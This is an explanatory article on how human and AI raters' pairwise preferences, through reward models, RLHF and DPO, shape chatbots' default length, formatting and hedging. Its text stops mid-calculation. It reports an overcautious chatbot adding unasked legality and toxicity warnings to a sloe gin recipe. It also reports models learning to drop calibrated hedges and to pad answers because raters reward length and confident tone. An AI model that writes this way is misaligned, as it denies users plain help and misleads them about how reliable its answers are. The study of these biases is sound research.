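# How annotators' preferences shape the default answer style of AI chatbots

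## How choices between two answers train a chatbot

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer the way they do partly because of choices people made during training. The company training a chatbot shows raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers) two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot until it writes answers that the second model scores highly. Raters choose partly on quality, such as which answer is correct, and partly on taste, such as whether they prefer long or short answers, lists or prose, firm verdicts or qualified ones. Those tastes influence the chatbot's default answer style, which is the length, format, tone and degree of qualification it uses when the user hasn't asked for a particular style.

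MultiPref, a public collection of such comparisons, includes a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and listed factors to consider, starting with style. The other said in 53 words that it depends on the individual's taste. Four raters compared the answers and disagreed about which was better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of such disagreements by cause and classified this one under verbosity, because the raters wanted different amounts of detail.

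### What users leave open

The person who asked about the necklaces did not specify the answer's length, its format or how firm its verdict should be. The chatbot still had to settle all three, so training has to supply defaults.

Many requests are like this. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives examples from five collections of test prompts that researchers use to grade chatbots. People ask for the best team in the league without naming the league, either to save time or because they are not yet sure what they need, and models fall back on generic answers. How common the problem is depends on what one counts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired participants had to pass a complete instruction on to a chatbot and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. That figure includes missing details of every kind, so it is at best indirect evidence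 about style. *ComplexIF* (2026), a paper on testing how well models follow instructions, says, by contrast, that real requests "routinely carry constraints" on format, length, style or wording. The two findings are compatible, since someone who asks for a short email has roughly fixed the length but left the tone and layout to the model.

Users also could not easily close the gap by stating every requirement. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports a test of 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, with some stated in the prompt and others left out. Models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and performance on these was more likely to drop when a developer updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse because models have trouble with long, complex instructions.

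### The steps in order

A language model starts out as a base model, which a developer has trained only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about an Arizona senator, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama base model further, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

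The standard pattern for this further training comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained.

OpenAI first collected prompts, over 96% of them in English. Most were requests that customers had sent to its commercial interface for software developers, and the about 40 contractors who served as raters wrote some more. The contractors then wrote good answers to around 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main language model at the time, to imitate those answers.

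The imitation model could now produce several different answers to the same prompt. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine sampled answers. Ranking is a quick way to collect preferences because it implies a choice between every pair of answers, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Each is a preference pair, meaning two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a rater chose.

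OpenAI used the preference pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer changed so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest version of the chatbot had 175 billion.

In the last step the language model wrote answers to a further 31,000 prompts, and here no human voted at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the language model so that high-scoring answers became more probable. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. What the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

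average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is the model before preference training, here the imitation model. The distance measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and training too hard against it exploits its mistakes. Developers can repeat this process, collecting new votes on the newest model's answers. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2.

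*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the one the reference model assigns.

Either way, the vote applies to the whole answer. Imitation instead trains a model to predict one piece of a word at a time, and it offers no example of a worse answer to avoid. Lambert draws this contrast and describes preference training as largely a matter of style. That makes sense because length, layout and overall firmness are properties of a whole answer and hardly show in any single word.

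Developers collect votes in different ways. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could not declare a tie. MultiPref's raters could either declare a tie or say whether one answer was clearly or only slightly better. Raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores serves as the vote. Much of this detail is lost before training. Anthropic reduced its eight-point ratings to a win or loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) excluded MultiPref's ties from its experiments, although ties made up about 26% of the votes.

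### Turning votes into scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to votes, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Give each answer a positive strength, and let A's chance of winning be A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If 55 of 100 raters choose answer A, solving the formula for the gap in scores gives rA − rB = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. The gap is about 1.10 if 75% choose A and about 2.20 if 90% do.

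The predicted vote depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding five points to every answer to the necklace question would change no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two sets of scores predict the same votes and lead to the same trained model if they differ only by a constant for each prompt.

To fit the scores, the developer calculates a penalty for every preference pair. The penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 0.20 higher than B, the penalty is 0.60 when the rater chose A and 0.80 when the rater chose B. If the model had instead given A a 90% chance, the penalties would be 0.11 and 2.30, so confident mistakes get large penalties. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty over the whole dataset.

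The formula does not include a rater's reasons. One rater may choose the 53-word necklace answer because it is short, and another because it describes the matter as one of taste. Both votes raise the same score by the same amount.

### Conciseness and nuance

Those two raters have different tastes, one for conciseness and the other for nuance. Conciseness is how few words an answer uses to convey its content. Nuance is how far the answer qualifies its claims, by naming conditions and exceptions or by expressing doubt. A word or phrase that qualifies a claim, such as "probably" or "it depends", is called a hedge.

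An answer's length does not determine how firm it is, so a developer could in principle set the two separately. "Silver, unless she mostly wears gold" contains a condition in only six words, while 400 words in praise of gold would be dogmatic if they left out that some people dislike it.

Every condition adds words, so exceptions are easily lost when a writer has to cut an answer to fifty words. But an answer can also be both long and hedged. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT still had faults, including that it could "give long hedging answers to simple questions". A rater who votes against such an answer may object to the length, the hedging or both.

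More detailed voting forms help only a little in showing whether raters reward length or firmness. MultiPref's raters gave separate verdicts on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as an overall choice, but length and firmness could each sway the verdict on helpfulness. Researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant, or separate their effects statistically afterwards.

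### How large the datasets are

MultiPref holds 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank*, 227 people voted, and every pair received two votes from experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) and two from ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each. Nvidia's released version has closer to 10,000 because it leaves out items on which the raters disagreed strongly; Zhang and colleagues put them back to study the disagreement. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts would make between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each ranking contained, though pairs from the same ranking are far from independent.

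Other developers combine public datasets. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a model trained on about 700,000 pairs from open datasets, including HelpSteer. Tülu 3, whose makers published the full recipe, used about a million pairs.

These documented cases may not be typical of the most widely used chatbots. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. No open model has yet been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

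### Human votes, AI judges and automatic checks

Many of the votes in these larger collections came from AI models rather than people. The pool of 700,000 pairs, for example, includes UltraFeedback, a dataset judged by a language model. AI votes are attractive mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

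Lambert's rule of thumb is that human votes are noisy but have little bias, while AI votes are consistent but more biased. A judge model that prefers lists, for example, would tend to choose them in pair after pair. Human raters surely have preferences as well, but they do not all share the same ones.

Developers don't need votes for some tasks. A program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward. Tülu 3 used this method on a small scale, with about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used it for most of its reinforcement learning, and its developers then added a final stage that mixed checkable problems with reward models trained on general preferences. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers train a number of specialist models,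 nine in Kimi K3's case, and then train one final model to match all of them. This presumably makes it harder to trace a habit of style back to particular votes.

Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt and applied by an AI judge. One of Lambert's examples is for a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Most of its criteria concern content, such as whether the artefacts come from different cultures, but one favours answers that avoid unnecessary detail. Because this preference for brevity is written down, anyone with access to the rubric can see it and dispute it.

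A person, or a model that stands in for one, still has to judge whether a 356-word answer about necklaces is too long, because no program can check this. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The leading companies still treat human votes as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they continue to buy them.

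## What raters reward: length, lists and detail

Raters don't usually have to explain their scores, so researchers infer what they reward by comparing answers that differ in length, layout and wording. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies this method to 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest link to the ratings, even though the researchers who collected the ratings had tried to keep length out of the comparison.

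### The PRISM ratings

The ratings come from PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. Participants began with a survey about what they wanted from an AI model, using sliders to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses".

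Participants then held up to six or seven conversations each. The instructions asked for two on any subject, two about the participant's own values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the ratings as scores from 1 to 100, which a developer can turn into preference pairs. The top-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. At the end, participants judged the top-scoring opening answer on seven qualities, such as whether it was factual or well written. They also said how much each quality had mattered to their choice and commented in their own words.

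### What earned points

Chen and colleagues compared each opening answer only with other answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt. Generous raters and easy questions raise all the scores in a conversation together, so they don't affect the comparison. They also controlled for the answer's position on the screen and for the model that wrote it, since a good model that happened to be wordy would otherwise make length look valuable. Their regression estimates how much the rating changes with one feature while the other eleven stay the same. Each step in the table is one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference in that feature among answers to a single prompt.

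| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Rating points per step |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines, on a log scale | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Caution | Warnings and caveats, on a log scale | +0.05 |
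| Refusal | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot provide", on a log scale | −2.14 |

Because the length measure is logarithmic, going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 60 to 120.

The effects are modest. A participant's best and worst scores for one prompt were typically 52 points apart, so a step in length changes the score by about a tenth of that range. The model and the screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Most of the variation therefore came from things the researchers did not measure.

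In PRISM's later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model. The longer one still tended to score higher, but the weight on length fell to 1.84 points. Kirk and colleagues note that two answers from one model are more alike and get closer ratings, which may explain part of the fall. The weights from the opening turns predicted participants' preferred answer in these later turns 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

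The weight on length also depended on the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in those on any subject, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. People may want longer answers when there is more to say, since a controversial question has several sides and a long prompt usually contains more to respond to.

### Length as a cue for quality

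Readers often can't tell directly whether an answer is informative. Chen and colleagues apply the lens model from psychology, in which people infer a hidden quality from cues they can see. To find the cues, the researchers compared participants' judgments of their winning answers with the measured features of those answers.

Length was one of the best predictors of participants' judgments. The longer the winning answer was relative to its rivals, the more factual and informative participants judged it to be, and the more viewpoints they thought it covered. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length was associated with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in each judgment. When the researchers used the winning answer's absolute length instead, the figures were 0.16 and 0.15. Participants also tended to rate answers with lists and headings as more helpful and creative.

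The density of specifics, measured as numbers and capitalised words (such as names) per 100 words, had almost no association with how factual participants thought an answer was. But a longer answer with the same density contains more names and numbers in total, so participants may have been responding to the total.

Nobody checked whether the answers were true. Participants gave these judgments after the conversation, and only about the answer they had already chosen, so someone who liked a long answer for another reason may have judged it accurate afterwards.

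### What people say they want

The PRISM survey had no question about length. Most participants rated the practical qualities as very important. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7, compared with 54.2 for reflecting the participant's own values. These are stated preferences, which often differ from the revealed preferences that researchers infer from what people choose or rate highly.

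Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to the text feature meant to capture it. On average the extra weight was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Poor measurement may explain part of this, since most of the text features barely tracked the qualities they stood for. The researchers then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of each model. This time, people who prized a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The survey answers therefore contain some information about what people like, but little about how long an answer should be.

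Asking people why they chose an answer doesn't reveal the role of length either. Their reasons closely followed how they perceived the answer on the relevant quality, but were only weakly associated with its measured length.

Text-matching rules applied to participants' written comments found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24%. Both figures are probably too low because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests a human coder would have found, although about a quarter of their matches were wrong.

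Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating answers, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. If the estimated trend holds at the extreme, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length about six points less weight than someone who never mentioned length, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The link also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. They detected no link for requests in the same conversation, which is odd because people wrote those just after rating the answers.

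Once the model included the requests, people's rankings of the seven qualities did not detectably improve it. Their absolute importance ratings did, mainly because people who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not anticipated. A settings page that asks whether users value accuracy or creativity would therefore tell a developer little about how long answers should be. Asking users about length directly is more promising.

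Even so, personal information barely helped to predict individual choices. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put pairs of unseen answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding a person's requests from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other kind of personal information did better. A more flexible model of the whole group, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the same participants, also found only marginal gains from training on one person's preferences.

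People's tastes can differ even though the gains are small. The researchers estimate that the weight people give to length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 on the same scale. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven marks longer answers down. But the typical participant held only six conversations, too few to identify those people.

### Answers longer than 57 words

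These results all concern very short answers. Kirk and colleagues told every model to use no more than 50 words, to keep length from influencing the ratings and to avoid tiring the participants. Models often exceeded the limit, and the median answer in the reanalysis had 57 words. In answers this short, extra words may well add something the reader needs.

The 53-word necklace answer in MultiPref would have been an ordinary length in PRISM, but the 356-word one would have been more than six times the median length. The PRISM ratings can't show whether people like answers of 350 or 400 words.

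Current chatbots often write replies between those two lengths. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment on how chatbot conversations affect people's values. The median first reply was 191 words from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The chosen answers averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130. Most of the evidence at these lengths suggests that raters prefer longer answers, though the preference looks mild.

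*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares PRISM with MultiPref and with votes from an arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers to their own questions. Each trait gets a score, which is positive if raters favour the trait and negative if they avoid it. Verbosity scored 0.26 in PRISM, 0.34 in MultiPref and 0.16 in the arena votes, so raters favoured it even outside PRISM, where answers had a 50-word limit. Structured formatting also scored above zero in all three, but lowest in PRISM, at 0.09, perhaps because headings are of little use in a 50-word answer.

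Length seems to matter more than layout in arena votes too. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a regression on votes from its own site, the best-known arena. Answer length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text.

An older paper, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), goes against the trend. It found that the answers people preferred and those they rejected had the same average length, about 50 words or word pieces, but it cautions that people may still prefer longer answers in general. An equal average can also hide a preference for length if the longer answers in a collection happen to be worse in other ways.

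### Where shorter answers win

People sometimes choose the shorter answer, depending partly on the subject. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest the reason behind each of 18,319 arena votes. It named thoroughness in 39% of cases and conciseness in 15%. Thoroughness was most common for politics and for food and agriculture, and conciseness for general knowledge and sports. This fits the PRISM result for controversial subjects, and it seems reasonable that someone asking for a match score wants one line.

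GPT-4o guessed those reasons, and it could see which answer was longer. The researchers showed a sample of the votes to 50 people, who picked GPT-4o's reason from a list more than 70% of the time. But these people were also guessing at someone else's motives.

The difference in length between two answers may matter as well. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers of up to 300 words in many languages, found that people's preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. *PARIKSHA* suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish, because the models wrote poorly in some of the languages. If so, the preference weakened because the text was bad rather than because it was long.

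*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compares which long-form answers people preferred with which ones GPT-4o preferred. The two disagreed in 419 cases, and in 248 of them the person chose the concise answer and GPT-4o chose the longer one. So at least some of the preference for length in AI feedback comes from the AI judges. Reward models can also add their own length bias.

None of these results gives a word count above which people prefer the shorter answer. There may be no single threshold, because the preference depends so much on the question.

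### Bulk or information

Longer answers could win votes because raters take length as a sign of knowledge, or because longer answers contain more of what people asked for. The votes look the same either way, but a chatbot trained on them would learn to pad its answers in the first case and to give fuller ones in the second.

There is good experimental evidence that people trust longer answers more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be right. They varied the explanation but kept the answer to each question the same. In one version of the experiment, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, and some answers came with only a statement of the model's confidence.

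People were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than with a short one, and least confident when there was no explanation. Long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to be meaningful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

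These experiments measured trust, though, not which answer people would choose. An explanation can also be worth having even if it doesn't help the reader catch a mistake.

Raters may not read all the extra words. De Langis and colleagues tracked what 300 crowdworkers read by blurring the text and having them reveal it with the mouse. People skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected, and the researchers conclude that people often decided partway through. Raters who stopped early would miss a fact in the last paragraph, but they could see the length of the blurred text from the start. Reading with a mouse is slow, however, and may encourage skipping.

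In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality, following instructions about such things as depth, precision and completeness. The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the lengths reversed.

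The researchers kept the top-level answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was now longer than the top-level answer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the original answers had 1,000 and 700 words, the new weaker answer would have about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on the new pairs. They chose the top-level answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

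To estimate how much of this is due to length, the researchers assume that being longer helps the top-level answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Its win rate was 20.3 points above chance when it was longer and 6.3 points below when it was shorter. The midpoint, 7.0 points above chance, is its estimated advantage at equal length. The other 13.3 points, about two-thirds of the original advantage, are attributed to length. The estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and the share of the advantage that does not depend on length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

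The lawyers may have been right, since the longer version of a weaker answer may add useful analysis, and the researchers point out that quality in legal work often lies in edge cases and detail. However, one of their results suggests that length itself played a part. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (more than 960 words). If the lawyers had been rewarding information, answers with a thousand extra words should have won more often than answers with a hundred, unless the extra material soon stopped being useful.

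Some research on AI judges argues that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. As *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes it, this research divides an answer's win rate into a part unrelated to length and a part that depends on its "information mass", a statistical estimate of how much information it contains. But this estimate doesn't distinguish true information from false. The paper also cites findings that verbose answers are often less accurate and that models tend to be wordier when they are uncertain. Readers who take length as a sign of knowledge could therefore be misled most on the questions the model knows little about.

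Another test is whether readers understand longer answers better. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after the researchers accounted for length. They did not assign the length of the replies, so students with harder problems may have received longer ones. If an experiment confirmed the pattern, it would mean that raters who vote for long, detailed answers are rewarding length that hurts understanding along with detail that helps it.

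## How raters treat hedged and qualified answers

Some of the extra words in a longer answer limit what it claims. If a user asks whether to repair a ten-year-old car, a chatbot might hedge with "probably not" or add a condition, such as "only if the work costs less than a replacement." It might also present the views of people who would repair it and people who wouldn't, or say that it depends on the owner's budget. Each makes the answer less firm, but some are more informative than others.

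### Hedges that inform and hedges that evade

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, separates wording that limits a claim from wording that only sounds careful. In the well-proportioned claim "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory", "some studies suggest" points to evidence, "may" weakens the claim, and "declarative" restricts it to one kind of memory. Bakhshi calls phrases that sound uncertain without doing any of this "performed hesitancy", such as remarks on how complex a question is. These phrases were about twice as frequent in AI-written argumentative texts as in human ones, but the models had been prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have raised the count.

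A well-worded hedge can still mislead if it is attached to the wrong claim. Hedging is calibrated when it tracks the chance of error, so that answers containing "I think" are wrong more often than answers without it. Evasive hedging is unrelated to the chance of error and lets the chatbot avoid the question. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives an example from Llama 2 13B Chat, an early Meta chatbot. Asked how to make sloe gin, the chatbot warned that this might be illegal in some places, mentioned toxic ingredients and recommended legal alternatives.

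The hedges that chatbots add unprompted are only weakly calibrated. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Someone using these hedges to tell wrong answers from right ones would succeed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers instructed the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

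Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing. For instance, "Of which tribe was this chief?" left out Geronimo's name. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, only 5.7% of their answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context. A condition such as "if you mean Geronimo" would have been useful in the rest.

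### A dislike of "perhaps" without a liking for "certainly"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined preference data to find out why models sound confident. They distinguished weakeners, such as "perhaps", from strengtheners, such as "certainly". An answer with neither is a plain statement.

The first test used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) 0.82, and replies with weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose a plain statement over a weakened one 99.7% of the time with a gap that large.

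The votes in the datasets behind that reward model were much closer. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to those with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty.

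The texts behind these figures differed in many ways besides hedging, so the hedged ones may have been worse for other reasons. One of the four datasets is labelled synthetic, so some of its preferences may not come from people.

Whether raters like "certainly" or dislike "perhaps" matters because the two preferences would produce different chatbots. If raters liked "certainly", training would fill answers with such words, and readers could learn to discount them. A dislike of "perhaps" leads to plain statements instead, and readers can't tell from the wording when the model was guessing.

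Readers treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capitals with an AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw only the beginning of each reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty and about as often when it was a plain statement, but they looked up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. Deleting "definitely" from a chatbot's answers would therefore do little about overconfidence, and the developer would have to restore the missing hedges.

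When asked to state their confidence, models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while their base models did the opposite. Raters' dislike of weakeners could also explain this pattern, even if raters have no taste for certainty. If a model has to use one or the other and weakeners score worst, training will favor strengtheners even though plain statements score higher still.

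### The penalty in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. They took questions with known answers from four collections and wrote each answer in a plain form, beginning "The answer is", and a hedged form, beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

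They argue that a reward model able to answer the questions should score the answers in this order:

right ≥ right but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

None of the five did so reliably. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Hedging a wrong answer usually lowered its score too. On school math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench2, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version only 0.7% of the time.

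Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. Before producing a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collected these lists for pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge. They averaged the lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that stands for hedging. For each new answer they removed the part of h that lies along p:

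new h = h − (p · h) p

The reward model's last step then calculates the score from the new list. If the direction captures only hedging, everything else about the answer still affects the score.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
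| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

A negative number means that hedged right answers did slightly better than plain ones. The OpenAssistant model's initial loss was small, but the model had little accuracy to lose, since it did no better than chance on ordinary answers to the mathematics questions.

After the correction, the effect of a hedge depended more on whether the reward model could identify the right answer itself. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged one on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Afterwards, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had picked the right answer and 33.7% of the time when it had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

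The method can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured how well the highest-scoring label correlated with whether the reward model had picked the right answer. Removing the matching directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each direction left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35, so a developer would have to tune the strength for each reward model.

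In the main experiment, the researchers used one stock hedge and questions with checkable answers, and they did not train a chatbot against the corrected scores. The penalty also can't be attributed to human raters alone, because people and AI models curated the Skywork training data together.

### Assertive answers seem more accurate

Hosking and colleagues provide more direct evidence about people. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the quality of the answers, marked errors and judged how assertive the answers were.

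Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the cautious answers got the worst ratings. But the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals, so this doesn't show that a cautious tone lowers ratings by itself. The researchers leave open whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive.

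The researchers compared crowdworkers' reports of factual errors with their own checks of a sample of 300 answers for each type of error, excluding refusals. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers call their checks a useful estimate, but not an unbiased one.

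Later experiments with people mostly point the same way, although they measured attention, trust or reliance rather than votes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a model's reasoning about a moral scenario. They planted errors in some of the reasoning, such as a missing step or an invented detail, and separately varied its tone with words such as "might" and "definitely". Participants said the reasoning contained an error 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model hardly changed. A confident tone may therefore help an answer mainly by making readers less likely to notice its mistakes.

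Confidence labels have a similar but small effect. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers at 3.77 on average when they were labelled high confidence and 3.62 when they were labelled low confidence, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people play a trivia game. The same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than the same hedge in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so listeners may learn less from a single "I think".

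### A vote on the capital of Tanzania

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers to a question about the capital of Tanzania: "The capital is Dar es Salaam" and "I think it's Dodoma, but I'm not certain." The capital is Dodoma, and a rater who looks it up will probably choose the hedged answer. A rater who can't check has to judge by the wording alone, and the experiments suggest that such raters will more often choose the unhedged answer.

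A vote for the plain answer raises its score and lowers that of the hedged one. Few other preference pairs mention Dodoma, but many contain "I think" or "I'm not certain". The reward model will therefore learn more about hedges than about Tanzania, and it will apply this to other subjects.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much checking matters. Suppose raters who check the facts score a plain right answer 0.4 points above the same answer with a hedge, which corresponds to about 60% of the votes. They score a hedged wrong answer 1.2 points above a plain wrong one, or about 77% of the votes. If the chatbot has a probability p of being right, dropping the hedge changes its average score by

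0.4p − 1.2(1 − p)

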